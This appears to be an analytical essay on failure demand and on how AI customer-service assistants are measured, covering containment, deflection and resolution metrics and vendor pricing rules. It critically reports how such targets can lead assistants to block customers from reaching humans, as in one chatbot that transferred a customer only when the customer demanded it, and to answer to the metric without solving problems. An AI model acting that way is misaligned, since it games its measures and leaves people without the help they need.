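# Measuring AI deployments by the work they push back onto humans

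## Failure demand, and where an assistant sits in a service

Companies and public bodies increasingly put an AI assistant between the people who need something and the staff who can provide it. The assistant may be a chatbot on a website, a voice bot on a phone line, or a system that drafts replies for staff to check and send. Managers often judge it by its deflection rate, the share of possible contacts that never reach a human. A deflection rate of 70% probably means that some of the work has gone, but not necessarily 70% of it. The rest may come back a week later, move to another department, or fall on the customer, and the rate would still be 70%. Distinguishing these outcomes requires following a person's problem from start to finish, across every contact it produces.

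### One refund, seven contacts

A writer at the Strategy Unit, an analysis team in England's National Health Service (NHS), gives an ordinary example. The writer had booked two single rooms for a walking trip, but the booking app failed and two friends ended up sharing a twin. The writer complained by email, sent the same message three times through the app, tried the company's AI assistant twice, and then spoke to a member of staff. The staff member ended up sending an email, as the writer had done at the start, and there was still no refund.

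A contact is one call, chat, email or visit, so the writer made seven. A problem is one need that a person brings to a service, however many contacts it takes to settle, and all seven contacts concerned the same problem. Phone and chat systems record contacts much more readily than problems. CX Central's *Failure Demand in Contact Centres* reports that at Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, a transfer to another line counted as a new call and the waiting time restarted from zero. A caller transferred three times would have looked like four callers, each with a shorter wait.

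A handoff is the transfer of a session from the assistant to a human agent, meaning a member of staff who deals with customers. A repeat contact is another contact about the same problem within a stated period, such as seven days.

The usual measures could misrepresent this case. The containment rate is the share of assistant sessions that end without a handoff, so the writer's first attempt with the assistant counts as a success if the conversation simply stopped. The resolution rate is the share of problems settled according to a stated test, such as the customer's confirmation or the absence of a repeat contact. This problem should count as unresolved, but a test based only on the chat could still have recorded a success, because the next contact came through a different channel.

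Work returns to humans in four ways: repeat contacts, handoffs, checking and repair by staff, and the customer's own effort. The hotel story shows all of these except checking and repair. Staff would have had to do that too if the assistant had told the writer that the money was on its way when nobody had issued it. Someone would then have had to discover the mistake, explain it and issue the payment. This is called rework, meaning staff time spent correcting or redoing something after an error.

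The customer's effort is the easiest of the four to overlook, because no system logs it. Turner, Wyatt and colleagues (2026), in *Could the concept of failure demand help improve the NHS?*, found that NHS statistics measure activity and waiting times but not the hours patients spend chasing referrals. The Health Foundation, the charity that commissioned their review, quotes a patient who had spent hours on the phone about an MRI scan despite knowing exactly where in the hospital the request was stuck. A service that spends money to spare people this gets no credit for it. One participant in the review's workshop said such improvements "just look like a cost rather than a productivity gain". A human-time account would include those hours, because it adds up the staff and customer minutes that go into a set of problems and compares the total with the number solved.

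### Value demand and failure demand

Most of the writer's seven contacts should never have been necessary. Such contacts are known as failure demand, a term from John Seddon, a psychologist who runs the British consultancy Vanguard.

Vanguard dates the discovery of failure demand to the 1980s, when banks moved telephone work from branches to call centres and call volumes soared. According to Vanguard's account, published by CX Central, the extra calls came largely from people ringing back because the first call had not solved their problem. Seddon (2009), in *NI 14 (‘Avoidable Contact’)*, instead begins the story at Dec Direct, which sold computer equipment by phone in the mid-1980s. Its manager wanted more revenue, and another consultant had proposed bonuses for large sales. Seddon expected bonuses to make staff pursue lucrative callers at the expense of everyone else, and suggested finding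 out why people rang. They listened to calls for three days and found that about half concerned things that had gone wrong, such as an item in the wrong colour, a confusing bill or a component that did not fit. Each of these calls took up a salesperson's time. The two stories are compatible, though neither comes with data that an outsider could check.

Seddon defines failure demand as demand caused by "a failure to do something or do something right for ...". This covers omissions as well as errors. A retailer creates failure demand if it refunds the wrong amount, or if it refunds the right amount but never tells the customer when to expect it. Value demand is the opposite. Vanguard calls it "demand we want", and Triarchy Press' profile *John Seddon* describes it as what the service exists to provide.

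To classify demand, the analyst listens where customers make contact and records what each one wants in the customer's terms ("I'm still waiting for my plumber") rather than the organisation's ("repairs, pass to scheduling"). Seddon also warns against counting a contact as value demand because staff managed to deal with it. If someone rings the council to ask how far a planning application has got, the call is failure demand even if the council can answer and the caller is satisfied, because in a service that worked well the person would not have needed to ring.

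The next step is to separate the failures that recur from the ones that don't, because only predictable failure demand is preventable. Things will always go wrong occasionally, and Seddon, following the quality theorist W. Edwards Deming, thinks that redesigning a service around every freak event only makes it more complicated. An analyst can establish predictability by tracking demand until a typical week becomes clear, or by tracing a cause through the service. For example, an analyst who knows that a council handles housing benefit and council tax separately can predict that some claimants will receive tax bills that the benefits staff have just told them will change, and will ring to ask why.

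### The 1,200 housing calls

The best-known application is to council housing. Seddon's team analysed 1,200 calls to a housing service, most of them from tenants who needed repairs, and Open University's *Capacity and demand management* uses the results as a teaching exercise. The team grouped the calls by what the tenant was asking for, then sorted the groups into value demand, such as "I need a plumber", and failure demand, such as "I'm still waiting for…" or a report that a repair had not worked. Under the rule described in *Failure demand* (Walley, Found and Williams, 2019), only a request that nobody has made before counts as true demand, so a call to ask when the plumber is coming does not count.

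Failure demand made up 80% of the calls. About 960 calls were caused by a failure, and about 240 were new requests. The most common types of call were all failure demand.

Sorting the calls showed that repair crews were turning up when tenants were out, failing to finish jobs in one visit, and taking too long to return. A manager who saw only the total would conclude that the call centre needed more people or, today, an assistant. The Open University course attributes the repair problems to a cost-control system that restricted spare parts, required too many sign-offs and scheduled crews rigidly. The landlord gave crews more control over their work. They began to ring tenants in advance and ask what parts the job would need, and suppliers delivered the parts to the site quickly. The course reports a much better service and less demand, but gives no figure for either.

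None of those changes took place in the call centre.

### What an assistant does with failure demand

If the landlord had installed an assistant instead, it could have looked up the schedule and told most of the 960 callers when to expect somebody. Staff would have answered far fewer calls, but the dripping taps would still have needed fixing.

An assistant can do three things with failure demand. It can answer, with little effort, a question that should not have arisen, as in that case. It can also create more failure demand, or help expose the cause so that somebody can remove it. The same assistant may do all three in one afternoon.

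An assistant creates failure demand when it gets something wrong. If it says that refunds take five days and the finance team takes ten, the customer contacts the company again on day six, and a human agent has to explain both the delay and the earlier answer. Targets can also create failure demand, even when nobody says anything false. Seddon describes service centres where limits on call length led staff to close problems instead of solving them, so the problems came back later. Tuning an assistant to finish sessions without a handoff risks the same result.

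An older argument blames the medium itself. *Why digital services fail*, from the British think tank Radix, calls digital media "useless at dealing with high variety demands" and gives Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, as its example. Turner and colleagues cite research in general practice suggesting that patients have to fit their needs into a digital form that doesn't fully capture them. This complaint was fair for online forms and menus but seems weaker for current language models, which can make sense of a problem in almost any wording. Still, an assistant without the authority to correct a payment can only describe a late refund, however well it understands the question.

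"Where is my refund?" is close to an ideal question for an assistant because it is common and has a definite answer in a database. The customer reads "your refund is being processed", confirms that this answered the question, and does not return that week. Most tests would count the problem as resolved, but the assistant has resolved it only if the customer just lacked information. A customer who needed the £80 is still waiting for it, and Seddon's planning applicant is in the same position.

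Some invented figures show how this affects the resolution rate. A retailer receives 1,000 contacts a week, each about a separate problem. Of these, 600 ask where a refund is and 400 concern something harder. The assistant settles 95% of the refund questions (570) and 40% of the others (160), a resolution rate of 73%. Human agents take the remaining 270. The retailer then finds out why its refunds run late and repairs the payment process, and the refund questions fall from 600 to 60. The same assistant now settles 57 refund questions and 160 others, or 217 of 460 contacts, so its resolution rate drops to 47%. The repair would therefore count against a manager with a target for the resolution rate, even though human agents have slightly less to do (243 contacts) and 540 fewer people a week have to ask where their money is.

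Turner and colleagues find the same flaw in health statistics, where every appointment counts as output whether it met a new need or made up for an earlier failure. Automated answers can still help customers. If the payment process will take a year to repair, a customer who gets an answer in twenty seconds is better off than one who waits half an hour for the same words. But automated answers become a problem when they remove the reason to repair the process, by replacing an expensive queue of angry callers that is hard to ignore with 600 replies that cost very little and that nobody notices.

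More hopefully, the assistant may make the cause easier to find. When a police force examined its own failure demand, in a project described below, twelve officers working part time took two weeks to go through 534 incidents. An assistant, by contrast, leaves a written record of every session, and a language model could sort those records by what customers say they want, as often as every week. Seddon would probably be unimpressed. In 2009 he complained about suppliers of software to track failure demand, arguing that managers do not need it and that it gets in the way of studying the work. His stronger point is that knowing the amount of failure demand does not remove it. An executive at Barclaycard Germany, whom CX Central quotes in support of Vanguard's method, recalled that the company often knew how much it had and "just could not get rid of it". Transcripts also omit people who never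 got through. Walley and colleagues found a similar gap at family doctors' surgeries, many of which kept no record of failed calls or of the appointments that callers turned down, so nobody could say how much demand there had been.

### England's attempt to count it

In 2008 the British government told every council in England to measure failure demand, which it called "avoidable contact". The measure was National Indicator 14 (NI 14), one of 198 new indicators for local authorities. Councils began counting in October 2008 for a first report due in April 2009.

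The official guidance, as Walley and colleagues summarise it, listed five kinds of avoidable contact: customers needing an unclear letter explained, reaching the wrong department, giving several departments the same information (such as a change of address), chasing progress, and coming back because staff had closed a request before finishing the work. All five have obvious counterparts in a service with an assistant, especially the last.

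The intended meaning of the percentage is less clear. The title of the official dataset, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *NI 014*, describes a proportion of customer contact and uses Seddon's definition almost word for word. The summary beneath it describes the total number of contacts divided by the number of resolved requests. A council that received 150 contacts, 50 of them avoidable, while resolving 100 requests would score 33% on the first description and 150% on the second.

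Seddon urged councils to ignore the guidance. He objected that it gave examples instead of a definition, and predicted unproductive arguments about which contacts counted. He thought its advice on sample sizes was irrelevant, since what matters is whether a failure recurs predictably. His main objection was to turning the count into a target, because he believed targets had caused much of the failure demand. For example, an eight-week target for planning decisions encouraged councils to refuse applications or ask applicants to withdraw them as the deadline approached, and the applicants then came back. He also reported that managers were already gaming the count. One county council had declared a suspiciously low 15% failure demand, apparently by classifying some of it as value demand, and other managers were having staff tell customers not to call back.

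The complaint about sampling is the weakest of these. Seddon's own team drew its conclusions from a finite batch of calls, and a careful sample is a reasonable way to find out what recurs. The complaint about gaming is harder to dismiss. Telling people not to ring reduces repeat contacts without solving their problems, and an assistant that hides the phone number has the same effect with less effort.

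Others disliked NI 14 for different reasons. Socitm, the society for public-sector IT managers, said it neglected how websites could help reduce avoidable contact. Councils worried about the cost of training and data collection, and about computer systems that could not share information. The government quietly dropped the indicator in March 2010, citing technical problems and reporting costs as the main reasons, and scrapped the rest of the national set that October. Walley and colleagues add that some council staff had been reluctant to report accurately. They regret that public services are no longer pushed to look at failure demand, but agree with Seddon that it works as a diagnostic tool and not as a performance measure.

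Advocates disagree about whether to count failure demand continuously. Seddon recommends an occasional snapshot. An earlier government report that favoured his method plotted failure demand continuously on a control chart, a graph that separates ordinary variation from real change. Walley and colleagues acknowledge that a chart would show when demand shifts, but warn that managers find it hard to watch a line rise without blaming someone. The case for continuous counting looks stronger for an assistant than it did for a council in 2008, because the software changes often and the records already exist, though the temptation to set a target is just as strong.

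### How well the concept holds up

The definition is awkward to apply. Progress chasing is one example. If a customer is told to expect a refund within five days and asks about it on day two, the payment has not yet failed. Perhaps the retailer explained the timing badly, or perhaps the customer is just anxious. If a customer types the wrong account number, the retailer did nothing wrong, unless its form accepted an impossible number or so many people make the same mistake that a better form would prevent it. Seddon's test of predictability helps with such cases, but it could also reclassify much value demand as failure demand. He argues that even a citizen's first report of a pothole is failure demand where potholes are predictable, since the council should have known.

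Turner and colleagues found no clear limit to what counts as failure demand in medicine. They ask whether it includes every preventable illness, and whether a patient who returns with the same complaint shows that the doctor failed or that the diagnosis was impossible to make the first time. They also ask how to tell an unmet need from an unmet expectation. They keep the scope narrow, counting only demand that arises within or between services because they did not meet a need effectively the first time. Randle and Kippin, whose typology they reproduce, use more categories. They reserve "failure" for errors and poor processes, and have separate headings for demand that people could avoid by behaving differently, such as the mistyped account number, and demand that somebody could have prevented earlier.

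If the boundary is a matter of judgement, two people sorting the same calls may disagree. Published tests of this seem to be rare, and the most useful one comes from the police project at Gloucestershire Constabulary, which did not follow Vanguard's method. *Implementing failure demand reduction as part of a demand management strategy* (Morris and Walley, 2021) reports that all twelve officers assessed the same five incidents. The less experienced officers varied more in how urgent they thought an incident was, but the group did not differ in how it assessed repeated activity. Five incidents is a small test, and the officers had trained together and built up a shared list of examples. Still, the result makes sense, because whether a caller had rung before about the same thing is nearly a matter of fact, unlike whether the call should have been necessary, which is a matter of opinion.

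The published shares vary enormously.

| Setting | What the share refers to | Share that was failure demand | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer sales, mid-1980s | Calls over three days | About half | Seddon |
| Council housing repairs | 1,200 calls | 80% | Seddon's team |
| Large UK insurer, before redesign | Customer demand at its contact centres | About 60% | Vanguard |
| Australian contact centres | All contacts | 31% on average | The centres themselves, in an industry survey that CX Central cites |
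| Gloucestershire police | 1,168 actions on 534 non-urgent incidents | 30% | Morris and Walley |
| One large general practice | 599 consultations | 19%, as "system failures" | A GP-led team that Turner and colleagues cite |

The consultants' figures are all higher than everyone else's, though not necessarily because they exaggerate. Consultants may be called in where things are worst, and a share of phone calls is a different quantity from a share of police actions. But Seddon has also put the avoidable share of contacts in local authorities and police forces as high as 80 or 90%, and the figure for Gloucestershire, the one police force in the table, was far lower. That figure probably misses some avoidable demand because it excludes calls that never became recorded incidents. When the force later sampled calls to its non-emergency lines, 19.5% were from people trying to reach an officer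 or get an update. Even with a generous allowance for those calls, it would be unwise to apply an 80% figure from one service to another.

Evidence that organisations can remove failure demand is even thinner, and much of it comes from people who sell the method. Seddon co-wrote the journal article that evaluated the housing work. In Vanguard's own account of the insurer, failure demand fell from about 60% to about 20%, the share of problems settled at the first point of contact rose from around 60% to over 90%, and the company switched off its automated phone menu. These improvements are impressive, but there was no comparison group and no outside check. *Lean & Systems Thinking in the Public Sector in Wales* (2010), a study for the Wales Audit Office, looked at three bodies that had already adopted systems thinking, so it is hard to say what would have happened without it.

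Walley and colleagues describe their study as independent, and they support the concept, but their evidence on primary care is indirect. It comes from a discussion among ninety experts, national statistics on calls to the NHS 111 helpline, and fifteen interviews with patients. Between 45 and 55% of the helpline's calls ended with advice to go to primary care. The researchers take this as a sign that many of those callers had been unable to see a doctor in the first place, which is plausible but still an inference. None of the pilot schemes for people with complex needs that Turner and colleagues reviewed had been tested in a randomised trial or compared with a matched group.

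Better evidence exists for the underlying mechanism, that an unmet need generates further contacts. James, Denholm and Wood (2024), whom Turner and colleagues cite, found that patients who had waited more than 18 weeks for planned treatment used health services significantly more than matched controls, especially general practice and hospital care. The concept of failure demand draws attention to where a contact came from, though Turner and colleagues concede some force to the objection that it is only rework and waste under a new name. Ordinary measures of efficiency cover how cheaply a service handled its contacts, so a service can score well on them even when many of those contacts were unnecessary.

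The Gloucestershire study is the most informative for anyone introducing an assistant, even though one of its two authors worked for the police force and it has no comparison group. Morris and Walley found that 168 of the 534 incidents (32%) involved at least one repeat or failure, and some involved as many as seven. The incidents needed 815 actions, and failures added another 353. Assessors judged that the police had satisfied the caller's needs in 76% of the incidents without repeats and 58% of those with them. The assessors also thought that the call handler could have dealt with 55% of incidents during the first call.

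In July 2018 the force reorganised its control room to settle more incidents remotely. In the first full month, 43% of responses were remote or at first contact, up from 26% in the same month a year earlier. But at busy times, staff were only recording many of the incidents marked for remote resolution and passing them on to local investigation teams.

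## How deflection, containment and resolution rates are calculated

The formula has a large effect on how often an assistant's chats count as successes while the customer still needs something, as one set of invented figures can show.

A retailer follows 1,000 people who each have one problem. Of these, 400 read a page on its help site and leave, and 600 open a chat with its assistant. Of the 600, 150 reach a human agent, 90 leave after sending one message, and 360 have a longer chat that ends without a handoff. Of the 360, 120 confirm that the assistant solved their problem, and another 100 contact the retailer again within seven days about the same problem. The remaining 140 say nothing and don't come back.

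### One log, many rates

The retailer's deflection rate treats all 1,000 people as possible contacts:

(400 + 90 + 360) / 1,000 = 85%

The retailer can count its chats, but it has to guess how many of the 400 readers would otherwise have got in touch. If only 200 of them would have, there were 800 possible contacts and the rate is 650/800, or 81%.

Suppliers also disagree about the formula. *What Is Ticket Deflection?*, published by Voiceflow, which sells tools for building assistants, compares the versions in use. Zendesk, which makes customer service software, divides the number of help centre users by the number of users who file tickets. If four people help themselves for every one who files a ticket, the deflection rate is 4. Decagon, a rival, divides deflected contacts by all attempted contacts, which gives 80% for the same traffic. A third formula subtracts tickets from self-service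 sessions and divides the result by self-service sessions. For the retailer, this gives 85% if chats count as self-service and 63% if only the help pages do.

The strictest version that Voiceflow describes counts a contact as deflected only if the customer doesn't return about the same issue within 24 to 72 hours. With a seven-day window, the retailer would have to remove the 100 people who came back, leaving 750 out of 1,000, or 75%. Even that figure assumes that none of the 400 readers came back, which nobody checked.

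The containment rate excludes the readers. The simplest version is 75%, because 450 of the 600 chats ended without a handoff. Definitions differ on how to count the 90 people who left after one message. Lazzaro (2023), in *why customer service leaders are sounding the alarm on containment rate*, defines containment as the share of users who leave without speaking to a human, so the 90 count as successes. Voiceflow says that containment excludes abandoned chats. Removing the 90 from both the numerator and the denominator gives 360/510, or 71%. A supplier could also count them as failures and keep them in the denominator, which gives 60%.

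If the retailer counts a chat as resolved when the customer doesn't return, it subtracts the 100 people who returned from the 360 longer chats and divides by all 600 chats, which gives a resolution rate of 43%. If it counts only the chats that customers confirmed were resolved, the rate is 120/600, or 20%.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Time window | The 90 abandoned chats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
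| Deflection | 850 people who did not reach a human | 1,000 people | None | Success | 85% |
| Deflection without repeat contact | 750 people | 1,000 people | Seven days | Success | 75% |
| Containment | 450 chats without a handoff | 600 chats | End of chat | Success | 75% |
| Containment, abandoned chats removed | 360 chats | 510 chats | End of chat | Left out | 71% |
| Containment, abandoned chats as failures | 360 chats | 600 chats | End of chat | Failure | 60% |
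| Resolution by absence of repeat contact | 260 chats | 600 chats | Seven days | Failure | 43% |
| Confirmed resolution | 120 chats | 600 chats | End of chat | Failure | 20% |

The true share of chats that solved a problem probably lies between the last two rows. Counting only confirmed resolutions leaves out satisfied people who close the window without responding, while counting every chat without a repeat contact includes people who gave up or tried a channel that the retailer didn't connect to the chat. A supplier can also raise the reported resolution rate from the table's 43% to 72% by dividing by the 360 longer chats instead of all 600.

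Each person in this log opens one chat, but real customers sometimes open several. Suppose the 100 people who came back did so by opening a second chat, and the assistant failed them again without handing them off. The retailer would then have 700 chats, 550 of them contained, and the repeat failures would have raised its containment rate from 75% to 79%. Counting people or problems instead of sessions avoids this, but the retailer then has to work out which contacts belong together.

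### Where containment came from

The vocabulary is older than chatbots. *Demystifying chatbot containment rates with analytics*, by the contact-centre software supplier Calabrio, traces "deflection" to the practice of diverting phone calls from staff to automated services. These were typically phone menus ("press 1 for your balance"), which the industry calls interactive voice response. A call was contained if it ended inside the menu rather than going through to the queue.

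This was a reasonable measure for a phone menu. A caller who hung up after hearing her bank balance had almost certainly got what she wanted, and the system recorded little else about her. The measure became less reliable as companies gave automated systems work without such a clear end point, but its use still spread. Calabrio cites surveys by the business software company Salesforce, in which the share of companies tracking case deflection rose from 36% in 2018 to 67% in 2022.

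By 2023 some suppliers had turned against containment. Lazzaro, a journalist writing for the assistant supplier Ada, collected their complaints. One of them, Simplr, estimated that in up to 20% of its "contained" tickets the customer had left because the chatbot was no help. The retailer's 90 abandoned chats are also 20% of its 450 contained ones. Kane Simms, a consultant, disliked the word "containment" because it made customers sound like a virus. The complaint doesn't depend on the critics' motives, though they had products to sell and Ada was promoting its own resolution measure.

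### How suppliers decide that a case is resolved

Several suppliers now charge for each resolution, so it matters financially whether a customer left satisfied or annoyed. To count resolutions, these suppliers need a rule that a computer can apply to millions of chats, most of which end without the customer confirming that the problem was solved.

Fin, the company formerly called Intercom, charges $0.99 per resolution. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines a resolution as "confirmed" if the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks", and "assumed" if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. Fin therefore charges when a frustrated customer leaves, unless the assistant detected the frustration and passed the customer to a human. Fin cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation, even in another billing period, but presumably not if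 the customer phones instead.

Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for a packaged assistant called Help Agent. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives the rules for what counts as a resolution, which came from a Salesforce senior vice-president. The session must contain at least two turns of messages and end without the customer going to a human, and the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative. However, explicitly positive feedback can make an escalated session billable. If the customer says nothing more, Salesforce treats the problem as resolved after two hours, or ten minutes if the session is by phone.

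In the launch announcement, Salesforce promised that if a customer "walks away unhappy, there is no charge", but under the detailed rules that is true only of customers who say they are unhappy. Martin asked about somebody who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, and the executive replied that the company cannot see why people leave or what they do next. Salesforce also said in the announcement that its own help site had resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries. If it used its billing rule to count them, those three million resolutions include some conversations in which the customer stopped replying.

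Under rules introduced on 18 May 2026, Zendesk waits longer, until 72 hours have passed without any follow-up from the customer, and then has a language model read the transcript. If the model judges that the assistant dealt with the request satisfactorily, the chat becomes a "verified resolution" and uses up part of the buyer's paid allowance. Otherwise, it is a "contained resolution", which is free. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes similar rules. To count as a resolution, a chat must include a complete answer, avoid a handoff, and pass a model's evaluation.

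| Supplier | When silence counts as a resolution | If the customer comes back | Price per resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | When the customer leaves after an answer | Fin cancels the charge, if it is the same conversation | $0.99 |
| Salesforce Help Agent | After two hours, or ten minutes by phone | The rule looks only at the original session | $2 |
| Zendesk | After 72 hours, if a model approves the transcript | A return within 72 hours stops the charge | Unpublished |

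Pluno, another supplier, puts Zendesk's price at about $1.50 for buyers who commit to a volume and $2 for those who don't, though its evidence is second-hand.

A model's reading is the most demanding of these tests, and it can be fairly accurate. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes Airbnb's customer support assistant, tests a model that judges whether a reply solves the problem. Measured against labels that experts had settled, the model scored 0.84 and a human baseline scored 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

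But a judge that reads only the transcript can miss errors that the transcript doesn't reveal. According to Lazzaro, Ada's measure tests accuracy by checking whether the answer follows from the company's own support documents, so a wrong answer based on an out-of-date document would pass. Zendesk criticises its rivals for counting a refund query as resolved when the assistant has only given the standard processing time. Zendesk's own judge might catch that case, since the answer is visibly incomplete, but it would have more trouble with an assistant that wrongly said the refund had been sent.

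It also matters who controls the model that judges resolutions. TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes* reports Zendesk's statement that its own evaluation model "independently" verifies each resolution. That model may be separate from the assistant, but Zendesk owns both and bills the customer.

### When the definition changes

Zendesk's new rules changed how it calculates its headline automated resolution rate, as well as its prices. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the old rate divided verified resolutions by all conversations. The new rate also counts contained resolutions in the numerator.

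Suppose the retailer uses Zendesk, the 90 people who left early got only a greeting, and the 100 who came back all waited until after the 72-hour window. If the model approves 200 of the 360 longer chats, the old rate is 200/600, or 33%, and the new rate is 360/600, or 60%, even though the assistant has not improved. The new rate would be 60% however many of those chats the model approved, so a test that Zendesk added to make resolutions more credible no longer affects the resolution rate that a manager sees first.

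Zendesk warned customers that their rate might rise, kept the two categories visible on the dashboard, and recalculated up to two years of past results. Comparisons between months on the dashboard should therefore be reliable, but a comparison of this month's dashboard with last year's board report would not be, because the report would still contain the old figures.

Earlier definitions could be looser still. Zendesk's 2024 pricing rules counted one type of automatic ticket reply as a resolution if neither the customer nor staff added a public reply within 72 hours. A team too busy to answer its tickets would therefore have recorded more automated resolutions. Zendesk stopped charging for those replies in the 2026 change.

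### What each price rewards

The vendors would also charge different amounts for the chats in this log. Fin would charge $356.40 for the 360 longer chats. If the assistant answered the 90 people who sent one message and left, their chats count too, and the bill rises to $445.50. If all 100 returning customers reopen their original conversations, the bill falls by $99. Salesforce would charge $720 for the 360 chats, as long as nobody left negative feedback. Its two-turn rule excludes the 90 single-message chats, and the 100 later returns don't change its bill. Zendesk would charge for the 200 chats that its model approved, which comes to $300 to $400 at the reported prices once the retailer has used up its allowance.

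Each rule makes some behaviour more profitable. When a customer disappears, Fin earns $0.99 if its assistant guessed at an answer but nothing if it asked a clarifying question, so an assistant tuned for revenue would ask fewer questions. Salesforce's rule would reward keeping a customer talking for a second turn, and Zendesk's would reward writing replies that look complete to another model. The suppliers may not tune their assistants this way, and they all have a reputation to protect, but a buyer who knows the rule can check for the behaviour it rewards. *Salesforce’s new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right* advises buyers to get the definition of a resolution in writing, because people will try to game any measure tied to money.

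Other ways of charging also have weaknesses. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* also offers a flat $2 per conversation, whether or not the assistant solves the problem, so a customer who has to come back costs the buyer another $2. Its third option charges for each action the assistant takes. Looking up an order takes two actions and costs $0.20, which is far cheaper, but the supplier earns more if the assistant takes more actions than it needs. Payment per resolution at least gives the supplier a reason to make the assistant useful.

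The differences may narrow because Salesforce now owns two assistants with different definitions of a resolution, priced at $0.99 and $2 per resolution. Salesforce (2026) agreed in June to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion, and Dina (2026), in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*, reported in September that the purchase had gone through.

### How a containment target blocks the way to a human

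A buyer can create a similar problem on its own. Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation*, a guest article by the analytics company CallMiner, describes a customer's attempt to cancel a subscription. The customer had paid for six more months, but the system showed the subscription ending in one month. The chatbot acknowledged that this looked wrong but kept explaining the cancellation policy, and it transferred the customer only when the customer demanded it.

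CallMiner's writer suspects a containment target. That is a guess, and a badly designed chatbot could do the same thing without one, but the arithmetic shows why a target would be tempting. Suppose the retailer makes customers fill in a form before they can reach a human agent, giving an order number, a date of purchase and a description of the problem. Of the 150 people who used to reach a human, 50 abandon the form. Deflection rises from 85% to 90% and containment from 75% to 83%. If the 50 never return, the resolution rate based on repeat contacts also rises, from 43% to 52%. The confirmed rate stays at 20%, because the retailer has solved no additional problems.

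Fin's documentation covers a similar case. Buyers can set Fin to collect information before it passes a customer to a person. Sher explains that if a customer asks for a person, is asked for information and then stops replying, the chat still counts as resolved and Intercom charges for it. This is hard to reconcile with the same page's promise that there is never a charge when a customer explicitly asks for a human. The rule for Fin's phone product is better. Intercom doesn't charge when a caller asks for a person or hangs up during the transfer.

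A containment target also lowers an assistant's score for handing over problems it can't solve. If the retailer's assistant had immediately handed over the 100 people who later came back, none of them would have had to make contact twice, but its containment rate would have dropped from 75% to 58%.

CallMiner recommends paying for usage instead, so that the supplier has no reason to fear a transfer. The buyer then pays for every minute that a chatbot spends going in circles, and so has a strong reason to make it give up sooner. But CallMiner leaves out that the supplier earns money from those same minutes. Fin's approach to escalation seems more promising, because buyers write their own rules for when the assistant must hand off to a human, and Fin charges nothing for handoffs under rules that apply to the whole workspace. It does charge $0.99 when a handoff is the planned end of a procedure,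 such as gathering the details of a damaged delivery for a specialist. This is one of the few pricing rules that allow for a handoff being the right result.

### Fewer offers of a human, nearly as many handoffs

Even a count of handoffs can mislead if it is based on the assistant's replies. Airbnb's old assistant used a single model to choose actions and write replies, so it could write that a human would help without having selected a handoff. In the new version, a large model chooses from a fixed list of actions, including a handoff to a human, and a smaller model writes the reply.

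Zhao and colleagues tested the change on live customers, randomly assigning 1,328 to the old system and 1,346 to the new one. Responses that sent a user to a human at the user's request fell from 5.60% of all responses to 3.08%, and responses that only offered a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. Together they dropped by 63%, but the rate at which customers were actually handed to a human fell by 4%, from 8.56% to 8.20%.

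A manager who saw only the first two figures might have cut the support team. Part of the explanation is probably that many of the old offers did not lead to handoffs. The count of responses also leaves out handoffs triggered by automatic safety rules, which would have continued much as before.

The researchers take the steady handoff rate as evidence that the new assistant was not keeping people who needed help from reaching a human. That is reasonable, but with about 1,300 users in each group, the test could easily have missed a change of one or two percentage points. A steady rate also doesn't show how many times users had to ask for a human. Human reviewers listed missed handoff cues among the new system's main errors.

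The share of users who solved their own problem rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the uncertainty ranged from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12. A longer test, with about 139,000 sessions in each group, showed a gain of about 1.8 points. The new assistant seems to be better at solving problems, but the size of the improvement could not have been inferred from the fall in offers.

### What containment is good for

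Even so, the retailer should keep counting contained chats. Counting them takes almost no effort because the software already records every handoff. It also requires no judgement, so two people who agree on how to count abandoned chats will get the same answer from the same log. Even Call Centre Helper's hostile article says containment is easy to measure and report.

Containment can also be measured immediately. If the assistant loses its connection to the order database at noon and containment drops from 75% to 50%, the retailer can see the fault that afternoon. A resolution rate with a seven-day window wouldn't show it until the following week, by which time several hundred people might have had a useless chat.

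Containment is most useful for planning how many staff to schedule. The 150 handoffs, at twelve minutes each, take 30 hours of staff time. If the retailer expects 900 chats during a sale and the containment rate holds, it can expect 225 handoffs, which would take 45 hours. A confirmed resolution rate of 20% wouldn't help with this estimate, because most of the customers who didn't confirm a resolution never reached a human.

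The plan needs correcting to include repeat contacts. If all 100 people who came back rang the retailer, its staff had 250 contacts to handle, not 150. At twelve minutes each, that is 50 hours of work, of which the containment rate accounts for only 30.

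## Repeat contacts and the queues they lengthen

The retailer could correct its staffing plan because its invented log showed that 100 people came back. A real company usually keeps separate records of chats, calls, emails and perhaps visits. It has to work out which entries concern the same problem before it can estimate how much extra work the repeats cause and how much longer everyone else waits as a result.

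### Deciding which contacts belong together

To find a repeat contact, the retailer has to recognise the person. A chat may come with a login or only a browser cookie, a call comes with a phone number, and an email comes with an address. Suppose that 40 of the 100 people opened another chat while logged in and 60 phoned, and that the retailer can match half of the phone numbers to an account. It will count 70 repeat contacts instead of 100. The retailer can also overcount, because a couple who share a landline, or an office with one outgoing number, can look like one customer calling repeatedly.

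When a retailer fails to link a customer's repeat contacts, the assistant tends to look better than it is. A customer who phones again from the same number after an unsuccessful call is easier to match than one who gives up on a chat and then phones, so the retailer misses more of the assistant's failures than the phone line's, even if it applies the same rule to everyone. Asking a sample of callers whether they have already tried the assistant would give a rough idea of how many of its failures go uncounted.

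The retailer also has to decide whether both contacts concern the same problem. The easiest rule is to compare the categories that staff or software attach to each contact, such as "delivery" or "billing". Broad categories inflate the count of repeat contacts, because two late parcels look like one unsolved problem. Narrow categories reduce it, because a question about a refund and a later complaint about the same refund get different labels. Comparing order numbers helps when both records contain one. A language model that reads both transcripts would probably do better than category labels, but somebody should check a sample of its decisions.

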